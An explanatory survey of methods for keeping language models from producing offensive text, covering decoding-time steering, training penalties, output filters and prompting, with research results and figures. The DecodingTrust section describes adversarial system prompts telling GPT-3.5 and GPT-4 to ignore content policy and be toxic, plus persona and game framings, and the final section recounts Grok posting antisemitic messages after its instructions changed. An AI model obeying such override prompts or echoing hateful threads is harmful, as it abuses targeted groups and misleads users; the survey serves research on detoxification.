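A program that bans the first piece of a word acts too early, and one that bans the last piece acts too late. Paech and colleagues avoid both errors by letting the model write the whole phrase and then going back. Their program, the Antislop Sampler, works as follows:

1. Generate a token and store the probabilities that the model gave at that point.
2. Search the text for any banned word, phrase or pattern.
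3. If there is a match, delete the text back to the first token of the match.
4. Lower the stored probability of that first token by a set factor.
5. Discard any token whose probability is less than a chosen fraction of the highest one, and draw again from the rest.
6. If the draw produces the same token again, accept it and ignore this match from then on, so that the program can't loop forever.

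The program now penalises "cat" only where the model has gone on to write "catatonic". It can also search for patterns, so one rule can cover several spellings of a swear word.

The penalty in step 4 is

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times 10^{-10s}$$

where *s* is the ban strength, from 0 (no ban) to 1 (effectively a total ban). This is the same as a logit bias of about −23*s*, applied at one position in the text instead of everywhere.

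Values of *s* in between give what Paech and colleagues call a soft ban. In their example, "tapestry" is on the list and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. The model begins "The art of" and gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99, with "Mural" next at 0.0005. With *s* at 0.2, "Tapestry" falls to 0.0099. The program discards tokens with less than a tenth of the top probability, which rules out "Mural", so the essay is about tapestry. If *s* were 0.5, "Tapestry" would fall to about 0.00001 and be discarded, and the essay would be about murals.

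In tests with *s* at 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of the listed phrases from ordinary writing but allowed them when a user explicitly asked for them. The phrases were clichés such as "voice barely above a whisper". Paech and colleagues did not test the sampler on toxic text, but they suggest doing so in future work.

A soft ban might let a model quote a slur in a witness statement, where no other word will do. But it treats a high probability from the model as a sign that the word is needed, and probability is a poor guide to whether a word is acceptable. A slur may be just as probable when a user demands one, or when an offensive opening leads straight to one, as when the model is copying a quotation. Backtracking also can't detect an insult that isn't on the list.

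Going back is slow because the program throws away text and writes it again. With 1,000 banned items, the sampler produced 69% less text per second, so a job took about three times as long. With 8,000 items, it produced 96% less, so a job took about 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures. The version they timed writes text in chunks and checks each chunk only when it is complete, so it throws away more text than necessary, and their lists contained phrases the model used constantly. A chat model that seldom writes slurs would rarely have to go back, so a list of slurs should slow it down much less.

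This version also needs the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each step. GPT-6 doesn't provide these probabilities while it is reasoning, so this kind of backtracking is mainly for people who run their own models.

### Training the penalty into the weights

A developer who has the weights can avoid the delay by training the model to disfavour the listed words. Unlikelihood training, which Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a penalty to the ordinary next-token loss:

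$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{actual next token}) - \alpha \sum_{c \in C} \log\big(1 - p(c)\big)$$

*C* is the set of unwanted tokens at that point in the text, and α sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the training text is "The men started to talk", the developer has listed "fight" as unwanted, and α is 1. The ordinary loss on "talk" is 0.41. The model gives "fight" a probability of 0.09 in that position, so the penalty is −log(1 − 0.09), or about 0.09, and the total is 0.50. If the model had given "fight" a probability of 0.9, the penalty would be 2.3.

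The penalty lowers the unwanted token's logit in proportion to the token's probability, so its effect is about ten times as strong at a probability of 0.9 as at 0.09. Once the model rarely writes the word in a given context, further training changes little in that context.

Penalising a word during training changes the model's weights, so its effect can depend on context, unlike that of a fixed bias. A developer can penalise a slur in abusive passages but not in quotations, and the model may learn the difference if it sees enough examples of both. If the developer penalises the word in every passage, the model will learn roughly the same crude ban as a word list imposes. Early work used the method against repetitive text and, in Li, Roller and colleagues (2020), other faults in dialogue, so it provides little evidence about abuse.

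Paech and colleagues developed a more selective method, final token preference optimisation, which trains the model on the sampler's corrections. Each time the sampler goes back, it records the token that started the banned phrase and several acceptable alternatives. Training then raises the alternatives' logits relative to the rejected token's until they exceed it by a set margin. A further penalty keeps the logits of all other tokens close to their original values.

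In one experiment with Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, this training lowered the rejected tokens' logits by 3.9 on average and moved those of unrelated tokens by only 0.3. This resembles a logit bias of about −4 that the model applies where a banned phrase would begin. Listed phrases became 85% less frequent, and writing quality didn't change. When Paech and colleagues removed the rule that stops the pushing, the rejected logits fell by 7.0 and 98% of the phrases disappeared, but the writing score dropped from 68 out of 100 to 20.

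## Can penalties at generation time take account of context?

A fixed penalty on "fight" treats a threat and a boxing report alike. To tell them apart, the program needs a second model that reads the text so far and estimates how toxic each possible next token would make it. The penalty then changes at every step. The best of these methods remove far more toxic text than a word list does, but they also repeat the second model's mistakes.

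*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that no word list could handle: "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". If the next token is "her", the sentence is probably about to describe an assault. If it is "his", he may just be picking up his coat.

### Steering with a classifier's gradient

While a language model writes, it stores internal numbers for each token it has already processed, and the earlier text affects later predictions only through these numbers. The plug and play language model (PPLM), which Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Plug and Play Language Models*, adjusts the stored numbers so that a small classifier rates the passage as less toxic. Writing *H* for the stored numbers, each adjustment is

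$$H \leftarrow H + \alpha \, \nabla_H \log P(\text{clean} \mid H)$$

The gradient, $\nabla_H$, is the direction in which a small change in *H* raises the classifier's estimate fastest, and α sets the size of the step. (The full method also rescales the gradient.)

Suppose *H* is a single number, currently 1, and the classifier's probability that the text is clean is 1/(1 + *e*^*H*), or 0.27. The gradient is −0.73. With α = 0.5, one step lowers *H* to 0.63. If the logit of "fight" is *H* − 1 and the other logits don't depend on *H*, the probability of "fight" after "The men started to" falls from 0.09 to 0.06. Two more steps lower it to 0.04. PPLM typically takes between three and ten steps before drawing each token.

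Without a restraint, this process soon produces nonsense that the classifier scores highly, much as reinforcement learning can exploit a reward model. Dathathri and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty and blend the adjusted probabilities with the original ones.

When GPT-2 was given openings that other researchers had optimised to provoke racist text, PPLM cut the share of toxic continuations from 63.6% to 4.6%. Results were mixed for ordinary openings that named an ethnic or religious group. Toxicity fell from 10% to 6% for one group and from 12% to 4% for another, but rose from 8% to 10% for a third.

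Later results for PPLM vary widely. When Gehman and colleagues applied it to GPT-2, the toxicity probability on non-toxic openings fell from 0.48 to 0.17, while their word filter lowered it to 0.43. Liu and colleagues applied PPLM to a larger GPT-2 and found almost no change, from 0.520 to 0.518. The difference could come from the classifier, which they had to retrain to fit the larger model, or from the method's many settings.

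### Comparing a clean model with a toxic one

A cheaper approach is to ask how likely each token would be in clean text and in toxic text. *GeDi* (2020) uses a small language model that can predict the next token under either label. Its training combines the ordinary next-token loss with a second loss for telling the two kinds of text apart. Bayes' rule turns the two predictions into a probability that the text will be clean if a given token comes next, and the program multiplies the main model's probability by it:

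$$p_{\text{new}}(\text{token}) \propto p(\text{token}) \times P(\text{clean} \mid \text{text so far, token})$$

Suppose the two labels are equally likely so far, and the small model gives "fight" a probability of 0.05 in clean text and 0.20 in toxic text. If "fight" comes next, the probability that the text is clean is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20), or 0.2. If that probability is 0.56 for "talk" and 0.5 for "leave", rescaling lowers the probability of "fight" from 0.09 to about 0.04.

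DExperts works directly with logits. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 (the expert) on online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and another (the anti-expert) on comments that at least half the annotators had. If $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the logits from the main model, the expert and the anti-expert, the new probabilities are

$$\text{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\big)$$

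Suppose the two small models give the same logits to "talk" and "leave", but the anti-expert's logit for "fight" is 1 higher than the expert's. With α = 2, the value Liu and colleagues used, the logit of "fight" falls by 2 and its probability drops from 0.09 to 0.01. A fixed bias of −2 would have the same effect here. But after "The boxers touched gloves and started to", the expert and anti-expert might give "fight" equally high logits, so there would be no penalty.

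The table gives Liu and colleagues' results for GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic openings (1,000 for PPLM, because it was slow). Perplexity here measures how improbable the output is according to a larger GPT-2, so a high number suggests odd or broken text.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 32.6 |
| Expert alone | 0.464 | 40.6 |
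| Further training on clean text | 0.360 | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 32.4 |

Used alone, the expert was little better than GPT-2, so most of the improvement came from the contrast with the anti-expert. The anti-expert also needs little data. With about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training, DExperts did roughly as well as GeDi.

Human raters noticed a smaller difference. They compared pairs of continuations for 120 openings and chose DExperts as less toxic than GPT-2 only 10 percentage points more often than the reverse. Most single continuations of a harmless opening are harmless, so the two in a pair often differ little in toxicity, whereas the toxicity probability is based on the worst of 25 continuations.

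### Reweighting the likeliest tokens with a reward model

Reward-augmented decoding, from Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, takes the *k* most likely next tokens, appends each one to the text, and has a small reward model score the results from 0 to 1. If ρ is the score and λ sets the strength, the new probabilities are

$$\text{softmax}(z + \lambda \rho)$$

Suppose the scores are 0.95 with "talk", 0.90 with "leave" and 0.50 with "fight". With λ = 10, the logits rise by 9.5, 9 and 5. Only the differences between these increases affect the probabilities, so the probability of "fight", whose logit rises least, falls from 0.09 to about 0.001.

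Scoring 20 candidates at every step would be very slow if the reward model had to reprocess the whole text each time. Deng and Raffel use a model that runs only from left to right, so it can store its computations for the earlier tokens and process just the new one. For a 20-token continuation, this cuts the number of tokens it processes from about 4,200 to 400.

Deng and Raffel repeated Liu and colleagues' test on GPT-2 Large and rescored the older methods' outputs with the 2023 version of Perspective. The toxicity probability was 0.257 for unmodified GPT-2, 0.055 for GeDi and 0.021 for DExperts. Reward-augmented decoding reached 0.014 at a strength of 50 and 0.005 at 100. The published figure for GPT-2 trained by reinforcement learning with PPO was 0.044, but they could not update it because the training had relied on an older version of Perspective.

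Reward-augmented decoding's advantage in fluency is less certain. Its perplexity was 13.1 at a strength of 50, against 32.4 for DExperts, but the two figures have different baselines. The DExperts figure is the one Liu and colleagues published, and their table gives unmodified GPT-2 a perplexity of 25.5, while Deng and Raffel's gives it 11.3. Relative to those baselines, DExperts raised perplexity by about 27% and reward-augmented decoding by about 16%.

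Strong steering damages the text. At a strength of 300, perplexity rose to 20.0 and the continuations became more repetitive, while toxicity could hardly fall any further.

### Why unfinished sentences are hard to score

Reward-augmented decoding multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\lambda\rho}$. The ideal solution of RLHF similarly multiplies each reply's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so λ corresponds to 1/β. Reward-augmented decoding therefore aims for roughly the same distribution as RLHF, without changing the weights.

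An exact match would require Cohen and colleagues' ideal bias, which averages over every way the model might finish the reply. The number of possible endings grows exponentially with length, so no program can check them all, and practical methods instead use a reward model's score for the fragment. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that this score can be meaningless. An ordinary reward model learns only from comparisons between finished replies, so its training loss is the same whatever score it gives an unfinished one. It might give the angry customer's polite answer +1 and the rude one −1, but give every unfinished version of both 0. The program would then choose every token but the last as if it had no reward model.

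This criticism applies most directly to ARGS, a 2024 method that uses an ordinary reward model. Deng and Raffel trained their reward model on every opening section of each comment, using the whole comment's label, so its score for a fragment approximates the average label of comments that begin that way, rather than being arbitrary.

Basing the bonus on an average score is still wrong. Suppose clean text scores 1 and toxic text 0, and half the possible continuations of "He shouted" are clean. The average is 0.5, so at a strength of 50 the phrase gets a bonus of 25, while a phrase that always leads to clean text gets 50. That gap practically bans "He shouted". The ideal bonus is the logarithm of the average of $e^{50r}$, where $r$ is the score. This comes to 49.3, almost as high as for the safe phrase, because the program can still steer the rest of the sentence towards a clean ending. Reward-augmented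 decoding can therefore put too large a penalty on openings that could lead to either clean or toxic text, including those that introduce a quotation.

To fix this, Rashid and colleagues train the reward model on pairs of fragments, assuming that the opening of the better reply is itself better. This gives sensible scores, but they prove that the result still doesn't match any single RLHF solution. When GPT-2 Large summarised forum posts, their method got an average reward of 2.36, compared with 1.57 for ARGS and 2.41 for PPO. On conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the gain over ARGS was within the margin of error, and GPT-4 rated a DPO-trained model's replies better 59% of the time. Neither test measured offensive language separately.

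### Filtering finished text

A filter avoids the problem of fragments by scoring only complete text. The program generates a response, scores it, and tries again if the score is too high. A variant called best-of-*n* always generates *n* responses and returns the one with the best score.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested a filter on a model with 1.4 billion weights. The program generated up to four continuations and stopped at the first one that a classifier scored below 0.01 for toxicity. If none scored that low, it returned the one with the lowest score. They graded the results with a separate tool, Perspective. They also tried PPLM, and pretraining the model from scratch on only the least toxic 22% of the documents.

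| Method | Non-toxic openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Pretraining on filtered data | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Output filter | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| PPLM and output filter | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Filtered data and output filter | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The figures are toxicity probabilities over 25 attempts. The simple filter beat both PPLM and the compute-heavy retraining. Human raters also found the treated models less toxic and ranked them in roughly the same order as Perspective. They saw little difference in grammar or sense.

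A filter can choose only from what the model writes, so toxic openings remained a problem. If an opening leads to abuse half the time, all four attempts will be abusive about 6% of the time, and even a perfect classifier will have no acceptable one to choose. Dathathri and colleagues saw the same limit when they selected for mood and topic. Choosing the best of several samples raised the share of text with the requested mood from 19% to 42%, but the share on a requested topic only from 11% to 16%, because the model seldom wrote about the topic by chance. Steering with PPLM raised the on-topic share to 47%.

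Welbl and colleagues' raters found that, after strong detoxification, most of the continuations Perspective still scored above 0.75 were not toxic, and many simply mentioned a minority group. Further filtering against such scores would remove harmless text and leave veiled insults that the classifier had never detected. Steering has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues describe their anti-expert as a model of overt toxicity, so it probably offers little protection against veiled insults.

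### Delay, cost and access

Deng and Raffel estimated the computation needed per token, where 1 is the amount the language model uses alone. The figure in the last row follows from Welbl and colleagues' limit of four attempts and excludes the classifier's computation.

| Method | Needs access to | GPT-2 Large | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Internal numbers and gradients | 4.0 | 4.00 |
| GeDi | Probabilities | 1.9 | 1.01 |
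| DExperts | Logits | 3.0 | 1.02 |
| Reward-augmented decoding | Logits of the top tokens | 3.4 | 1.03 |
| Output filter | Text only | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |

The small models that steer generation in GeDi, DExperts and reward-augmented decoding use the same amount of compute whatever the size of the language model, so they account for almost none of the total when that model is large. PPLM uses more compute as the language model grows, because every adjustment runs through that model.

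The figure for PPLM also assumes only one adjustment per token. By the same arithmetic, ten adjustments would multiply the computation by about 31. *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (2022) reports that PPLM took around 80 minutes to write 50 samples, using 30 adjustments per token. FUDGE, a related method that scores candidate tokens with a small classifier, wrote 50 samples in 50 seconds. Part of the gap is because FUDGE produced its samples in batches, while PPLM produced them one at a time.

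A filter adds a different kind of delay, because the reader can't see any of the reply until the program has checked all of it. A steered model can display its text as it writes. Generating the attempts in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation, so best-of-10 always takes ten times as much as a single reply.

Access to the model is the larger obstacle for most companies. Of the methods in the table, only the filter works with GPT-6 while it is reasoning. Partial access was enough when Liu and colleagues steered a small version of GPT-3 using only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, and its toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111.

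That experiment also worked because GPT-3 and GPT-2 divide text into the same tokens. DExperts adds three lists of logits together, so all three models need the same vocabulary. GPT-2 experts can't steer LLaMA without some way of translating between their vocabularies, so the 1.02 in the table is a calculation of how much computation it would take, not an experimental result. A reward model can score LLaMA's text, but it splits the words differently. At a strength of 100, reward-augmented decoding left a toxicity probability of 0.081 in LLaMA 65B, compared with 0.005 in GPT-2 Large. Deng and Raffel suspect that the difference in tokens distorted the reward model's scores, and they recommend a reward model from the same family as the language model.

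### Detoxification without training in 2025 and 2026

The lowest toxicity in recent work comes from TIDE, which Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) describe in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*. TIDE changes the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens. It adds random noise to them several times, has the model complete each noisy version, and scores the completions with Perspective. If a noisy version leads to a less toxic completion, TIDE shifts the embeddings towards that version. It repeats this until the toxicity score falls below 0.5. The shifts are so small that the embeddings still correspond to the same words.

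Saglam and Kalogerias tested GPT-2 Large on 1,199 openings that tend to produce very toxic text, generating three completions for each. The toxic rate is the share of openings for which at least one completion scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

| Method | Toxic rate | Perplexity of output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 4.1 |
| DExperts | 0.562 | 4.2 |
| GeDi | 0.250 | 7.5 |
| Reward-augmented decoding, strength 50 | 0.120 | 5.5 |
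| Reward-augmented decoding, strength 100 | 0.046 | 7.2 |
| TIDE | 0.003 | 5.5 |

TIDE also gave a good balance of toxicity and fluency on Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2-2B, none of which had been through safety training. But the comparison favours TIDE in two ways. The method makes repeated attempts until one scores below 0.5 on Perspective, and the test counts outputs that score above 0.5 on Perspective, so a rate near zero is almost guaranteed. TIDE still led when Detoxify scored the outputs, although Detoxify was also trained on Jigsaw's data. The main test also used a temperature of 0.1, at which the model picks its most probable token nearly every time. Saglam and Kalogerias found that the rival method SASA hardly worked at that setting because its adjustments were too small to change which token was picked. The same may be true of DExperts, which did far better in its own paper.

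The comparison does not include a plain output filter. On GPT-2, TIDE generated nine completions per round and averaged about three rounds, so it used nearly 30 completions for each one it returned. A filter with 30 attempts at a normal temperature might do as well and would not need access to embeddings. TIDE took up to 9 seconds per prompt, compared with about 1 second for reward-augmented decoding.

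Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, read off the next-token predictions that a model's intermediate layers would make, find the layer where safe and unsafe text differ most, and use it to push the final prediction away from unsafe tokens. This requires no outside classifier while the model writes. On a set of adversarial prompts, the share of safe responses from Qwen2-7B rose from 42% to 58%, compared with 51% after DPO, while a fluency score (higher is better) fell from 7.8 to 7.5. On a version of Llama 2 without safety training, the share rose from 36% to 51%, but DPO reached 56%. The prompts asked for many kinds of harmful content, so the results are weak evidence about insults in particular.

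Some recent methods barely reduce toxicity. Tian, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Detoxification of Large Language Models through Output-layer Fusion with a Calibration Model*, blend a small clean model's internal output into that of a larger one. Across four versions of Llama 2, the average toxicity score fell by between 0.01 and 3.3 points out of about 40. Without an extra step to align the two models' internal numbers, toxicity rose in three of the four. Perplexity stayed low, but that doesn't rule out obvious failures. In both examples printed in the paper, the treated model replaced the abuse with the phrase "up the upcoming re-election", although one opening was about a Hollywood actor and the other was a string of insults unrelated to any election.

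## How far can written instructions keep a model inoffensive?

A company that can only send text to a model and read the reply can still influence what the model writes by adding text to the input. The model computes its logits from everything it has received so far, so adding text at the beginning changes the predictions for every later token without changing the weights. For example, "The men started to" is more likely to continue with "fight" after the heading "Police report" than after "Minutes of the gardening club".

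An instruction such as "Be respectful" is just text at the start of the prompt, and it may have little effect on a model that has only been pretrained. Such instructions barely changed GPT-3's output, but they did change InstructGPT's, because OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions.

Developers can use prompts against offensive text in several ways, and some of them need more than text access:

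| Technique | What the developer supplies | Extra work for the model | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Instructions before the conversation | Reading the instructions | Text |
| Examples | Sample requests with good replies | Reading the examples | Text |
| Review and rewrite | A request to check and correct a draft | Writing the reply about twice | Text |
| Self-debiasing | A description of the unwanted trait | One more prediction per token for each trait | Probabilities |
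| Contrastive prompts | Polite examples and abusive examples | Two more predictions per token | Probabilities |

### Asking a model to check its own draft

A model can correct an offensive draft only if it can detect that the draft is offensive. To test this ability, *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) gave models a text followed by a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?", then compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. If "Yes" had a probability of 0.3 and "No" 0.1, the model's estimated probability of a threat was 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%.

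The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance. The largest, GPT2-XL, agreed with Perspective's labels 72.7% of the time on average, and the largest T5, a Google model with 11 billion weights, agreed 87.3% of the time. Current models are far larger and have had much more training, so they should do better, but they can still make systematic mistakes, such as confusing the use of offensive language with the mention of it.

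Rewriting can also take place before training, so that the developer does it only once. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, instructed a model to rewrite hateful texts while keeping their meaning, and lowered the logits of toxic tokens during generation. They generated several versions of each text and selected among them by toxicity and similarity to the original. After fine-tuning on the rewritten texts, GPT2-XL's toxicity probability fell from 0.42 to 0.18. They used Detoxify both to help select the rewrites and to score the final model, so some of the drop may come from fitting the model to Detoxify's scoring. The drop also combines the effects of the instruction, the penalties and the selection.

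### Self-debiasing

Schick and colleagues' main method puts the model's knowledge of offensive text to use before a token is chosen. The program runs the model twice on the same text *x*, once as it stands and once after a description of the unwanted trait, such as "The following text contains a threat:". The description encourages the model to write a threat. Any token that becomes more likely after it is suspect, and the program lowers that token's probability in the real text:

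$$\Delta(w) = p(w \mid x) - p(w \mid \text{description}, x)$$

$$p_{\text{new}}(w) \propto p(w \mid x) \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta(w) \ge 0 \\ e^{\lambda \Delta(w)} & \text{if } \Delta(w) < 0 \end{cases}$$

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Here is the calculation for "The men started to", with invented probabilities for the second run and λ = 10:

| Next token | Original | After the description | Δ | New probability |
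|---|---|---|---|---|
| talk | 0.67 | 0.50 | +0.17 | 0.73 |
| leave | 0.24 | 0.20 | +0.04 | 0.26 |
| fight | 0.09 | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.01 |

"Talk" remains 2.8 times as likely as "leave", because the method changes the balance only between suspect tokens and the rest.

Schick and colleagues tested the method on GPT2-XL with the 1,225 openings from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to produce very toxic text. They used six descriptions at once, covering traits such as threats and profanity, and penalised a token if any of the six made it more likely.

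| Method | Continuations Perspective rated toxic | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 45.7% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 34.7% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 29.5% | 21.4 |
| Word filter | 44.5% | not measured |
| Further training on clean text | 51.5% | 18.8 |

At λ = 10 the method did about as well as a list of 403 banned words, and at higher strengths it did much better. Further training on clean text did worse than the list of banned words, the reverse of Gehman and colleagues' result. This may be because Schick and colleagues used only 10,000 clean documents, compared with about 150,000 in the earlier experiment.

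Human raters also judged continuations of 100 of the openings. They found 39% of GPT2-XL's continuations toxic without the method and about 20% with it at λ = 100. They rated the text produced with the method slightly more fluent, even though its perplexity was higher.

The method can fail when the model is almost certain to produce abuse. One opening quoted a man swearing at a mother in a police report, and GPT2-XL continued it with repeated death threats. With the method applied at λ = 10, it wrote exactly the same words. The formula may explain this. If a token already has a probability of 0.95, the description can raise it by at most 0.05, so at that setting the penalty can't reduce the token's weight by more than about 40%.

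Each description requires its own prediction, so using six of them means seven predictions for every token.

### Contrastive prompts

Self-debiasing compares ordinary text with text that follows a description of abuse. Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen (2022), in *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction*, compared two sets of examples. One contained kind sentences, such as "Everyone loves kittens", and the other contained racist, sexist and vulgar ones. If $p^+$ is a token's probability after the kind examples and $p^-$ its probability after the abusive ones, then

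$$p_{\text{new}}(w) \propto p(w) \times \left(\frac{p^+(w)}{p^+(w) + p^-(w)}\right)^{\omega}$$

This is close to GeDi, but it uses examples in place of a specially trained small model. The exponent ω sets the strength. In the GeDi example, the fraction was 0.2 for "fight" and 0.5 for "leave", so ω = 10 would reduce the odds of "fight" against "leave" by a factor of about 10,000.

At its strongest setting, the method was competitive with PPLM, though the text became less fluent as toxicity fell. The abusive examples took up about 900 tokens, most of the 1,024 that GPT-2 could read at once. Wingate and colleagues therefore trained short sequences of embeddings to imitate the long examples. A single embedding often worked best, perhaps because it kept only their general abusiveness and lost the details.

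Wingate and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion weights, and found that larger models were harder to steer. When they used one model's predictions to steer another, predictions from the smallest model always worked best. These were pretrained models, so the pattern may not hold for models trained to follow instructions.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 under good and bad instructions

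In 2023, newer models followed system prompts more closely than older ones, including prompts that asked for abuse. In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave openings from RealToxicityPrompts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 under two system prompts. The neutral prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." The adversarial prompt added that the model could ignore OpenAI's content policy and should preferably be toxic, rude and disrespectful. The table gives the toxicity probability over 25 continuations.

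| Model | System prompt | Non-toxic openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (largest) | None | 31% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | Neutral | 1.2% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | Neutral | 0.3% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Adversarial | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | Adversarial | 100% | 100% |

The neutral prompt doesn't mention offence, so the improvement over GPT-3 must come almost entirely from training. An adversarial prompt of a few sentences cancelled that improvement, making both models far more toxic on harmless openings than GPT-3 had been with no prompt. Wang and colleagues repeated most of the adversarial text in the user's message, so the models were not responding to the system prompt alone.

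They then wrote 33 system prompts to find out which kinds were best at eliciting toxic text. Some asked the model to play an offensive character, and others disguised the task as a scoring game or a computer program. Plain instructions were the most effective type on average, especially explicit requests to add swear words. GPT-4 was more toxic than GPT-3.5 on average, probably because it followed instructions more accurately.

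A prompt can also make a model more offensive without asking for abuse. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) cites earlier research in which assigning ChatGPT a persona, such as the boxer Muhammad Ali, made its output more toxic. The same survey found that most models scored low for toxicity in its own tests.

### Does naming a forbidden thing make it more likely?

Schick and colleagues described the unwanted trait instead of forbidding it because people rarely introduce a sentence with "The following text is not racist" unless it has something to do with race. A model trained on human writing might therefore respond to the phrase by writing about race. Models of the time also handled negation badly, so the word "not" might have had little effect. This argument was about pretrained models, and Schick and colleagues didn't test it.

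*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing written instructions directly. The researchers gave open models about 1,200 toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts, once with a neutral system prompt and once with a prompt that forbade toxic content. They compared ordinary instruction-following models with versions that developers had trained further to reason step by step. The scores are averages from Perspective, given as percentages.

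| Model type | Neutral prompt | Toxicity forbidden | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 17.7 | 13.5 | 24% |
| Reasoning, by imitating a stronger model | 20.3 | 13.8 | 32% |
| Reasoning, by reinforcement learning | 31.4 | 20.9 | 33% |
| Reasoning, by fine-tuning on worked solutions | 41.9 | 40.9 | 2% |

Forbidding toxicity reduced it in every group, so naming the forbidden behaviour didn't backfire on average. But all the openings were already toxic, and the worry about backfiring applies most to harmless conversations, where the prohibition would be the only mention of abuse. The prompt also forbade toxicity only in general terms, and one that listed specific slurs could have a different effect.

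The last row shows that later training can almost eliminate a prompt's effect. Kini and colleagues' figures show that the models trained with reinforcement learning started out more toxic than the originals, but a prompt forbidding toxicity still cut it by a third. They go further than these figures support when they conclude that reinforcement learning also weakened the prompt's effect. They base that conclusion on the models being more toxic than the originals even when the prompt forbade toxicity. The models had between 1.5 and 14 billion weights, so these effects may differ in size in the leading systems.

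### What clearer instructions change

A prompt might help a model distinguish bad requests from good ones, or it might simply make the model refuse more of both. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these effects in 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They wrote system prompts with eight different priorities, such as refusing, answering or asking for clarification, each at three levels of detail. If *H* is the share of unsafe requests a model refuses and *F* the share of safe ones, then

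$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

where *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher *d′* means that refusals separate safe from unsafe requests better. A lower *c* means that the model refuses more readily.

The most detailed prompts included instructions for uncertain cases. Compared with vague prompts, they lowered *c* from 0.51 to 0.36 but barely changed *d′*, which went from 2.36 to 2.41. This corresponds to refusing 80% of unsafe requests and 5.8% of safe ones, up from 75% and 4.6%. The model refuses more unsafe requests mostly because it is more likely to refuse any request.

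Instructions also changed behaviour only modestly. Prompts that prioritised refusal raised the share of refusals from 15.5% to 20.8%, and prompts that asked for safe alternatives raised the share of such replies from 2.8% to 6.8%. The requests covered many kinds of harm, so these figures aren't specific to offensive language. The evidence on the leading models is also thin, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested each of the three commercial ones on only about 30 requests.

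### Grok in July 2025

Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI changed the system prompt of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. One new line instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Another told it to assume that subjective views from the media were biased.

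A second change followed at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said a code update had accidentally restored some old instructions, and it identified three lines as the cause of the behaviour that followed. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two were instructions to understand a post's tone and context and reflect them in the reply, and to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.

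On 8 July, Grok began posting antisemitic messages. Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that an account under the name Cindy Steinberg had called children killed in the Texas floods "future fascists", and Grok responded with an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Adolf Hitler, and it later described rounding people up and sending them to camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler". CBS News reported that Grok acknowledged misidentifying the woman behind the account but kept posting antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation.

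The faulty update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot's replies on X. xAI blamed the instructions, not the underlying language model. It said the instructions led Grok to copy the attitudes of earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, and to set aside its "core values" in order to be engaging. Musk said Grok was too compliant with users' prompts.

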